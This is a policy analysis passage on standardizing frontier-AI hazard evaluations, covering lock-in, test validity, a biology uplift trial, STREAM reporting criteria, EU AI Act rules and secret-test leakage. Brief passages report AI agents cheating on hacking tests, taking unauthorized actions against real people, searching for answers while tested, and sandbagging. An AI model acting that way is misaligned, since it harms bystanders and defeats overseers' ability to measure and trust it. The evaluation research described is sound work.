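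The comparison is limited because the GDPR covers companies of nearly every size, whereas the FRONTIER Act exempts most of them. Large technology companies did not write the GDPR, and many lobbied against parts of it, yet Google and Facebook still gained market share. A rule can entrench incumbents no matter who writes it, so removing companies from the drafting committee would not solve the problem.

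Research on companies' influence over AI rules suggests that they push more for leniency than for strictness. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it or steer it toward some goals at the expense of others. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials for a less demanding AI Act, and that some of its proposed changes later appeared in the text. However, the experts were giving opinions, and TIME's reporting doesn't prove that officials made the changes because OpenAI asked.

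Evidence from Europe on industry's influence over the rules is mixed. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and about a thousand participants could contribute. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large developers had received separate workshops with the drafters. But Meta refused to sign the code, so this access did not produce a result that satisfied every large company. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that more than half the members of the European committee writing technical standards for the AI Act worked for companies or consultancies. Those members had the opportunity to influence the standards, but the finding doesn't show how they used it.

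On this evidence, lenient rules and evaluators who aren't independent are a bigger danger of industry-written standards than the cost of testing. Exemptions can remove most of that cost, but not all of it, because customers may insist on an approved model even where the law doesn't. Hassabis told reporters that going through the tests would be a "prestige kind of asset". A small developer might then have to pay for an assessment to compete, just as small advertising firms lost business when websites preferred larger suppliers.

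Charging developers in proportion to their revenue, and having a common fund choose and pay the assessors, would reduce both the cost to smaller developers and the assessors' dependence on the companies they assess. If one company earned $50 billion, another earned $50 million, and each needed a $5 million assessment, a fee of 0.02% of revenue would cover both. The larger company would pay $10 million and the smaller one $10,000. The larger company would probably object to paying for its competitor's assessment.

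## The case for waiting: measurement methods are still immature

Even an independent, well-funded committee could standardize the wrong test. People who would rather wait argue that nobody yet knows how to measure dangerous capabilities well, so a standard written now would probably lock in a poor method. Developers would build software, train staff and collect years of results around it, and might keep using it after a better one appeared.

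### How an industry gets stuck with a method

Economists call this lock-in, and their usual example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives three reasons why the QWERTY layout outlasted its rivals. Typists' skills had to match the machines (technical interrelatedness). Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to offices, which encouraged more people to learn the layout (economies of scale). Retraining typists was expensive (quasi-irreversibility).

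A standard capability test would have all three features. Its questions, harness, grader, human baseline and pass mark work only in combination. Its scores become more useful as more developers report them. A new test requires recruiting experts again to set a new human baseline.

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that an industry can get trapped in a worse standard when a better one is available. If firms are unsure what the others want, they may all stay with the old standard, a result known as excess inertia. This can't happen if all the firms want the same thing and know it.

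Suppose several developers share a test, and a better one appears that will stay useful for three years. Switching costs each developer $4 million. The new test is worth $2 million a year to each of them if everyone uses it, but only $1 million a year to a developer that uses it alone and has nobody to compare scores with. Over the three years, a developer that switches ends up $2 million ahead if all the others switch too, but loses $1 million if none do. It will therefore switch only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the others will follow.

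If the new test will be useful for only 18 months, even a joint switch loses money, because each developer spends $4 million to gain $3 million. But these sums count only the developers' gains. The public would also benefit from a test that caught more dangers, while a developer might prefer the old test because it caught fewer.

An industry can also adopt a new standard too quickly. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the switching costs, which slows adoption, but that fear of being left with the old standard can also cause an industry to switch too soon.

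Economists still disagree about whether the keyboard case involved any real loss. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dismiss it as a myth. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that their way of classifying lock-in was of limited use to historians and could mislead policymakers. Klein (2007), in the critical blog post *Paul David on Path Dependence*, notes that people have also seriously contested the facts of David's other examples, such as the choice between alternating and direct current. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants met their users' needs very efficiently.

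If QWERTY was about as good as its rivals, its survival shows that standards last, but not that they do harm. Lock-in is a reason to wait only if a better method is likely to appear and users are unlikely to adopt it. Better methods of testing AI are very likely to appear, but it is less clear that developers would ignore them, since OpenAI gave up on two widely used programming tests within about five months in 2026. However, developers have less reason to replace a test for dangerous capabilities that misses dangers than to replace a flawed programming test, and a law that named the test would make it harder to replace.

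### Does a test measure what it claims to?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In a safety assessment, a virology exam has construct validity if models with higher scores are more useful to someone doing virology.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well language model benchmarks support the claims their makers base on them. The research team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

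Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A written virology exam could have a similar problem if its writers choose questions with clear written answers.

The review is weaker evidence about hazard tests, because it ends with papers from 2024 and covers subjects such as reasoning and programming. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. Some hazard tests are better than the average test in the review. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has a human baseline, which only about a third of the reviewed papers offered.

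*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks that a test maker can run: whether tests of the same ability give similar results (convergent validity), and whether those results distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Researchers are still adapting these checks to AI, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does for 56 benchmarks.

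Hazard tests may have particular trouble with discriminant validity. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that scores on safety benchmarks often rise along with general capability. If that is true of a virology test, a cutoff score would mostly flag the newest models, regardless of how much they could help with a virus.

### How much elicitation is enough?

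*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risk. For example, testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have, and small changes in a prompt can change the result.

It is not obvious how many attempts at a task a tester should give a model. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 tries and 99.5% in 50. The right number depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make, and on whether the attacker could tell which one had worked.

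A well-elicited score also does not show how much harm to expect. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. To estimate the risk, an assessor also needs a threat model, and many of the worst cases have little or no history on which to base one.

Ziosi and colleagues also sort the problems by cause. They find no scientific consensus on how to keep tests valid and reproducible as models improve, or on how to infer real-world effects from the results. But they blame poor implementation for developers' inconsistent use of risk thresholds and the weak independence of outside assessors. A standard can make developers apply what people already agree on, but it can't settle the open scientific questions.

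In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the tested settings. In the same article, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex.

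Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, said that test results are still among the best evidence about safety. Mallen thinks the tests provide fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't doing it for some long-term goal.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

The clearest example of the gap between test scores and real ability comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a laboratory study in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group had the internet without AI tools. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

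Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modeled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome would be how many people completed all three.

Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with access to only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

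The models looked more useful when the researchers measured partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

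Models of the same period did very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article by one of the trial's organizers (METR, 2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better still.

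The two studies measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. But a regulator who relied on virology questions in early 2025 would have concluded that o3 was better than most experts, and could easily have expected novices to do far better in the laboratory than they did. Experts and experienced forecasters did expect more, predicting on average that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks.

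### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagreed

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

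Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues later analyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models were partly responsible (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by the biosecurity group SecureBio in November 2026). Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose materials and a method, which requires no manual skill. The original data suggested that 56 people with models had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had then succeeded, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. The new analysis found that only 29 had used the right materials and method. The success rate among people who could have succeeded was therefore 41%, not 21%.

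The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Newer models might therefore help novices more, but researchers can't tell how much from the old conversations and would need to run another trial.

The original trial also doesn't show that the 2025 models were harmless. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, because so few people finished. The participants were all novices, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. METR expects trials with teams of experts working on new weapons to be substantially harder to design. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

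A standard set in early 2025 using written questions would probably have overstated what novices could do with a model, while one set in early 2026 using this trial might now understate it. The tests are also still changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on routine laboratory data, because existing tests may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

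### What waiting would cost

Developers will keep releasing models while the science matures. Without a common standard, each will go on using its own method, which is probably no more mature than a shared one and is harder for outsiders to check. A company can also get locked into a private method. And there may never be a good time to stop waiting, because if Reuel is right that evaluations lose accuracy as systems become more complex, the methods could be worse in two years than they are today.

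Current testing is weak partly because it is rushed, which better science wouldn't fix. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, and that SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. A rule on minimum testing time would not commit anyone to a particular test.

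Common methods could also produce the data that the science lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that developers measure uplift with different tasks, criteria and reporting, so researchers can't compare the results or build on them. Researchers could get a larger sample by pooling trials, but only if the trials measured the same thing with similarly capable models. By a standard approximation, four trials the size of the one in Cambridge would together have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

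Such trials are affordable for large developers. METR puts the cost of the Cambridge trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Time is a bigger obstacle, since four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers can use on every model. It says this makes sense only if developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once people have downloaded it.

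A standard could also define a worrying result. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to name the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold improvement, and then test whether the data rule it out. The pooled estimate from the Cambridge trial makes a fivefold improvement on a typical task unlikely, but it is compatible with a doubling. The trial is therefore reassuring if the threshold is a fivefold improvement but inconclusive if it is a doubling.

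The choice of definition depends on how uplift relates to harm, which is still a matter of judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk converged after they learned the Cambridge results, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, which could have had the same effect.

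Finally, some good practices need no further research. Testers already know how to report a margin of error, yet most of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed did not use one when comparing models. Bean and colleagues themselves see a pressing need for shared standards and have published a checklist of good practice.

These replies justify setting common rules for reporting and basic procedure now, and asking developers to run some of the same tests so that researchers can compare the results. They don't justify making a model's release depend on a fixed score, because nobody has shown which score corresponds to danger.

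| Layer | Mature enough to standardize | Not yet mature |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Names for methods and their parts, such as "uplift" and "human baseline" | How much uplift counts as "significant help" |
| Reporting | Model version, tools, number of attempts, refusals, participants' backgrounds, margins of error, and the time and access evaluators had | A single risk score that combines all the evidence |
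| Procedure | Control groups and preset main outcomes for uplift trials; checking automatic graders against human experts; minimum time for outside testers | How much elicitation is enough; how to choose harmless tasks that predict dangerous abilities; what to do when a model recognizes a test |
| Specific tests | Shared question sets for tracking models and comparing research | Question sets as a substitute for laboratory trials; trials with teams of experts |
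| Pass marks | None for biological weapons | The score at which a model becomes dangerous |

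## The middle position: standardize procedures and reporting, leave the tests open

Under the middle position, developers choose their own questions, tasks and trials but follow common rules for running and reporting them. Regulators can require this even if nobody yet knows which tests are right. Outsiders can then judge whether a reassuring result came from a serious attempt to find dangerous capabilities.

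People often mention procedures and reporting together, but they constrain a developer in different ways. A procedural rule governs what the developer does, and a reporting rule governs what it has to disclose. A regulator could write either one for most of the choices in an assessment:

| Choice | A procedural rule | A reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Give outside testers at least 20 business days | State how many days they had |
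| Elicitation | Give the model the tools and attempts a realistic attacker would have | State the tools, attempts and token budget |
| Access | Let outside testers use a version without safeguards | State which versions they could use |
| Review | Have someone outside the testing team check the conclusion before release | State who checked it and whether anyone disagreed |

A developer can obey every rule in the right-hand column and still test badly. SecureBio got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra. Disclosing this would have satisfied the reporting rule on timing, but such a short period would still have broken the procedural rule. Reporting rules are easier to agree on, but they work only if someone reads the report and can act on it.

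### What a developer must report under STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* shows how detailed a reporting rule can be. It has 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Red-teaming and uplift trials would need further rules. The paper's eight authors consulted 23 outside experts, including some from AI companies.

The first group concerns the threat. A report must name the capability the test measures and describe the attacker, the route to harm and the kind of help that would be worrying. It must also explain what a score could prove. In one of STREAM's invented examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% lacks expert skill, but a higher score only means the developer should test further, because answering the questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. The report must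 include at least one sample question and answer, with any dangerous details removed.

Nine criteria cover how the test was built and scored. They include the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and who checked it. For open-ended answers, the developer must describe the human graders and how far they agreed, or identify the grading model and say whether anyone compared it with human experts. The developer must also disclose changes to a published test. For its o3 report, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended one. The change probably improved the test, but a reader who assumed the original format would misunderstand the score.

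The report must identify the model version, the active safeguards and the techniques used to elicit the model's abilities. A developer that tested only an earlier version has to estimate how much that version differs from the released one. STREAM notes that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages performance. A developer that tests only a version without safeguards could therefore underestimate the model's abilities.

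The next two groups cover the results and the comparison with people. A developer must give typical or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. It must also describe how it recruited the human comparison group and got them to perform well, or explain why it had no group.

The last group deals with the conclusion. Developers must say what evidence would have overturned it, whether they registered that in advance, and how they expect models to perform in the near future. They must also disclose notable disagreements and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

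Not every criterion applies to every test. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline needs to meet only 20 of the 28, since it has no graders to describe. The information must appear in the model report, even if the developer has published it elsewhere. A developer may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party provides a statement about them.

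### Grading an imaginary report

Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. Suppose a company describes a virology test with written answers, and a reviewer grades six of the criteria:

| Criterion | What the company wrote | Points | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | The model answered all 48 questions | 1 | Nothing |
| Example | One question with a sample answer | 0.5 | Whether the question is typical of the test |
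| Meaning of the score | A low score is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill | 0.5 | The cutoff, the reason for it and when the company chose it |
| Graders | Three employees with microbiology PhDs | 0.5 | How the company recruited them for the task |
| Grading process | Nothing | 0 | The instructions, whether graders knew which answers came from the model, and how they settled disagreements |
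| Agreement | The graders largely agreed | 0.5 | A statistic showing how much |

The report earns three out of six points, and the company could earn the other three by adding a few sentences, without improving any of the questions.

Five people graded two real reports with a nearly final draft of STREAM, and its wording was then clarified. Reed and colleagues later used the standard to review the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

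Some of STREAM's criteria give full credit for admitting to poor practice. A company must say whether it chose its cutoff before or after seeing the results, but either answer is acceptable. If it never checked its automatic grader, it can earn full credit by briefly explaining why. This is consistent with STREAM's purpose, which is to grade reporting. STREAM warns that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are highly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. A regulator who wants companies to set their cutoffs before seeing the results needs a procedural rule that requires it.

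Better disclosure about each test also leaves developers much of their freedom to choose favorable tests. STREAM applies only to the tests that appear in a report, so a developer could run five tests, describe the three most reassuring ones perfectly and lose no points. To close this gap, a rule would have to make developers list every test they planned or started, ideally before they had any results.

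### Rules for running the tests

The US standards agency NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on both procedures and reporting. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2, January 2026) covers choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. It starts earlier in the process than STREAM and applies to any subject, but like STREAM, it doesn't specify which tests developers should use. It also covers only automated benchmarks, while developers also rely on red-teaming and uplift trials to judge biological risk.

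Elicitation is probably the hardest part to standardize. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising a model's computing budget changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the leading models seem to be improving. If a procedure fixed the budget at one million tokens, all developers would test the same way, but they might all underestimate their newest models.

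A rule could instead require developers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the attacker in the threat model could afford. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with one million tokens, 35% with ten million and 36% with a hundred million. Ten million looks like enough, but if the score at a hundred million were 50%, the developer would have to continue or admit that it hadn't found the model's limit. This procedure can work with any set of tasks, and it doesn't become outdated when models learn to use larger budgets.

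Other rules would cover problems that don't show up in a score. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a procedure should require someone to read records of what the model did. In one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents also took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, and the institute has since changed the security of its testing environment. An honest report afterward would not have protected those people, so a regulator also needs a rule about how to contain models during tests.

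### What Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires

European law already requires both a common method and the best available one, and the two can conflict. Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

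The wording requires the protocols and tools to be both standardized and state of the art. These conditions can conflict, because a method has to stay the same long enough for people to agree on it but change when researchers find something better. A new laboratory trial might be the best method available, but it isn't standardized if only one company knows how to run it. Companies might also keep using a standard virology exam long after models have become too capable for it to be useful. For some dangers, there may be no test at a given moment that meets both conditions.

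The law is easier to follow if "protocols" means the way people conduct a test. A rule that developers must set their scoring method in advance can stay the same for years while they replace the questions. "Tools" is more awkward because it could mean either shared test sets or shared software into which testers load their own tasks. In 2024, AISI released software of the second kind, called Inspect, for anyone to use. Such software leaves developers free to choose the tests, although a fault in it could affect everyone's results.

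The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly takes this approach. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and lists acceptable kinds, including question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but it doesn't prescribe a set of tests. Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and the people who run them must be qualified and have adequate resources. Elicitation must match what realistic attackers could do and reduce the risk of sandbagging.

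Developers must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched properly and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception is understandable while there are so few experts, but it means the code requires less outside testing when evaluators are scarce.

The code's reporting rule is stricter than STREAM's in one useful respect. A developer must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. STREAM lets the developer choose its one example, provided it says whether the example is typical. Random sampling makes it harder for a developer to pick examples that make a good impression. But the full report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

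The code sets common rules for how developers work and lets the tests follow the state of the art. This arrangement may be temporary. Under Article 55(2), developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized European standard exists. A developer that follows the standard will then be legally presumed to comply, to the extent that the standard covers its duties. If the standards committee writes particular tests into the standard, companies will have a strong reason to use them even if better ones have appeared. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard has to show the European Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

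### How much access is "appropriate"?

The code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which could cover almost anything from a chat window to the model's internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make the term more precise. They match each level to one of the standards that the code mentions in defining "appropriate":

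| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough | Matching term in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending requests and reading the outputs (black-box) | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word (grey-box) | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
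| AL3 | Full internal access, including the ability to retrain the model (white-box) | Comprehensive | A dramatic jump, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative methods |

These levels are useful because some tests are impossible without deeper access. In the sandbagging contest that AISI led, the most effective technique was to train the model on a correct example. An evaluator at AL1 couldn't try this, even with thousands of requests. If a report specifies that outside experts found no dangerous capability at AL1, rather than just that they found none, an informed reader can tell what the experts couldn't have checked.

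Access also includes time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research both had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with more time can design tests for each model and fix the tests that don't work.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. The probabilities a model assigns to possible words can reveal details of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan an attack, and even an honest one who works for several companies may carry one company's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and precautions that other industries already use. They concede that some privacy technology needs to become more efficient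 before anyone can rely on it at scale.

The proposal's matching of the levels to the code is an interpretation, and developers may prefer one that suits them. A company could claim that AL1 is always appropriate because it counts as "best practice". But the proposal ties AL1 to minor updates and low-risk models, which gives a regulator grounds to reject that claim for a major new model.

### Britain's plan to start with best practice

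The British government wants to develop good practice before writing formal standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI offered to work with developers on practices that could later inform technical standards. It said it was not trying to impose requirements. The prime minister had committed in September to work toward standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

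Some of the groundwork is international. In July 2026, AISI announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* that a network of public institutes had completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In related industry work, the Frontier Model Forum published preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations in March 2025.

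This order makes sense for an immature science, because an institute can correct guidance much faster than a legislature can correct a law. It also lets developers find out which rules are workable. But companies that test poorly can ignore voluntary guidance, and a common minimum standard would matter most for them.

AISI also warns that risks are now emerging during development, before a model is released. STREAM is designed for reports that companies publish alongside releases, so a company could comply with it fully and still run a dangerous model internally for months without reporting anything. The middle position therefore needs rules about when companies must test, as well as what they must report.

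### What reporting rules did for medical trials

Critics of the middle position worry that developers will produce complete paperwork about weak tests. Supporters can reply that people do better work when they have to describe it. Medicine has about three decades of experience with this question.

In 1996 a group of researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials of medical treatments. Many journals endorsed it. The current version, from 2025, has 30 items, including how a trial's researchers assigned patients to groups and which outcomes they planned to measure.

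Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist, covering 16,604 trials, in *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*. On 25 of 27 measures, reporting looked more complete in journals that endorsed the checklist, though only five of the differences were statistically significant.

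The largest difference was in allocation concealment, a basic safeguard that prevents the staff who enroll patients from knowing which group the next patient will join. If they know, they can steer healthier patients toward the new treatment. In endorsing journals, 45% of trial reports described this safeguard adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. More than half of the reports in endorsing journals therefore still fell short. The comparison may exaggerate CONSORT's effect, because better journals may be more likely to endorse it and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences.

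A checklist does little if nobody enforces it. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness in Published Articles* (Speich and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomized trials in which some reviewers received reminders of important reporting items. The reminders didn't make the published articles more complete. Medical journals can at least reject a paper, but an AI company publishes its own system card, so nobody can send it back for revision unless a regulator takes on the editor's role.

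*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) found a problem closer to favorable test choice. The team checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had said in advance they would measure. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which rules out undisclosed changes to those outcomes. In 58 trials, the team found enough missing or unexplained new outcomes to write a letter of correction, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. Endorsing the rule had not stopped undisclosed changes or ensured that editors corrected them.

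However, Goldacre and colleagues could find the discrepancies only because the researchers had recorded their plans beforehand. This is a strong argument for pairing any reporting standard for AI tests with a procedural rule requiring registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) suggests that registration could have a large effect. Among large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 17 of 30 published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when the trials had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains part of it.

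### Did better reports mean better trials?

The evidence that reporting rules improved the trials themselves is much weaker. *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time* (Dechartres et al., 2017) examined 20,920 trials. The share that did not clearly explain how they generated the random assignment fell from 69.1% in 1986–1990 to 31.2% in 2011–2014. Inadequate methods of assigning patients also became less common. This fits the idea that researchers improve their work when they have to describe it. But medical training, ethics committees and funders' demands also changed during those years, and the study can't separate their effects from CONSORT's.

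A poor report can also leave out good work. *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares and colleagues, 2004) compared the published papers from 58 cancer trials with the original protocols. All of the trials had adequate allocation concealment, but only 42% of the papers reported it. If the same is true of AI companies, some of their reports with low STREAM grades omit details of good testing, and better reporting would reveal it.

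An AI developer has a stronger motive than most medical researchers to leave a test weak, because a finding of danger can delay its product. Disclosure may embarrass the developer into improving its tests, particularly if customers or insurers read the reports, but experience with disclosure in medicine doesn't justify counting on that. If a weakness could hide a serious danger, as when the model refuses every question in a test, it would be safer to prohibit it than to wait for readers to complain.

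### Well-reported scores may still not be comparable

The middle position's best feature is that it keeps developers' tests varied while giving readers the details they need to find out why two results disagree. But knowing how two tests work isn't enough to put their results on one scale. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on one format of the Virology Capabilities Test and 44% on a harder one. If another company's model scored 50% on the harder format, a careful reader would know not to compare that with o3's 59%. But if SecureBio hadn't also run o3 on the harder format, the reader couldn't tell that the other company's model had done better.

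Human baselines don't make results from different companies' tests comparable unless the companies recruit similar people. To rank models, or to check whether one developer's threshold is looser than another's, someone has to run at least some of the same tests on all the models.

Under the middle position, an outside body could still run a small shared set of tests on every covered model and publish the results for comparison. Developers would still be responsible for choosing tests that fit their own models, and the shared score wouldn't decide whether a model could be released. If a developer's own tests suggested much less danger than the shared ones, the developer would have to explain the difference.

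## Should standard tests be secret or published?

If an outside body runs the same tests on every model and publishes them, researchers anywhere can check the questions and the answer key, but any developer can train a model on them. Keeping the tests secret makes that training harder, but everyone outside the body then has to trust that the questions are sound and the grading is fair.

The questions in a hazard test can themselves be dangerous. A good question about why a virus culture failed shows which step tends to go wrong, and the answer explains how to fix it. A few hundred such questions and answers would make a useful troubleshooting manual. If developers train future models on the published answers, the test could also help create the ability it was meant to detect. Publishing tests is therefore harder to defend in biology than in mathematics or programming.

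A "secret test" can mean that the assessor hides the questions, the criteria (what the test covers, how the grading works and which score has consequences) or the results. A good reason for hiding the questions often doesn't justify hiding the criteria or the results.

### How a secret test leaks

The most direct way to leak a secret test is to run it. Most commercial models run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so an assessor who sends a model 600 secret questions also sends them to those computers. A developer that keeps records of what users type could find the questions afterward. The assessor can ask the developer not to keep records, which requires trust, or can run the model on its own computers, which requires the developer to hand over the model, its most valuable property. In 2026 some models also searched for the answers or the scoring rules while being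 tested, so assessors now have to protect a secret test from the model as well as from its developer.

Scores also leak information, even if nobody outside sees the questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on the public rankings of machine learning competitions. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept sets match the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On a test with 600 questions, starting with 100 random sets would give a combined score of about 59%, and starting with 600 would give about 71%.

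Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Even an honest developer could accidentally fit its model to the hidden questions in a virology test by adjusting its safety training fifty times and keeping each change that lowered the score.

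### How many rounds can one test serve?

Using test scores to decide what to build next is a bigger problem than testing many models. If a developer built all its versions before seeing any scores, a 600-question test could score about 4,000 of them, with a 95% chance that every score was within 10 points of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. That guarantee no longer holds once the developer bases new versions on earlier scores.

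Statisticians call data kept back for checking results a holdout set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse a holdout set safely by revealing very little information about it. The method, Thresholdout, compares an analysis's result on the data the analyst can see with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they differ, the analyst receives the holdout result with some random noise added.

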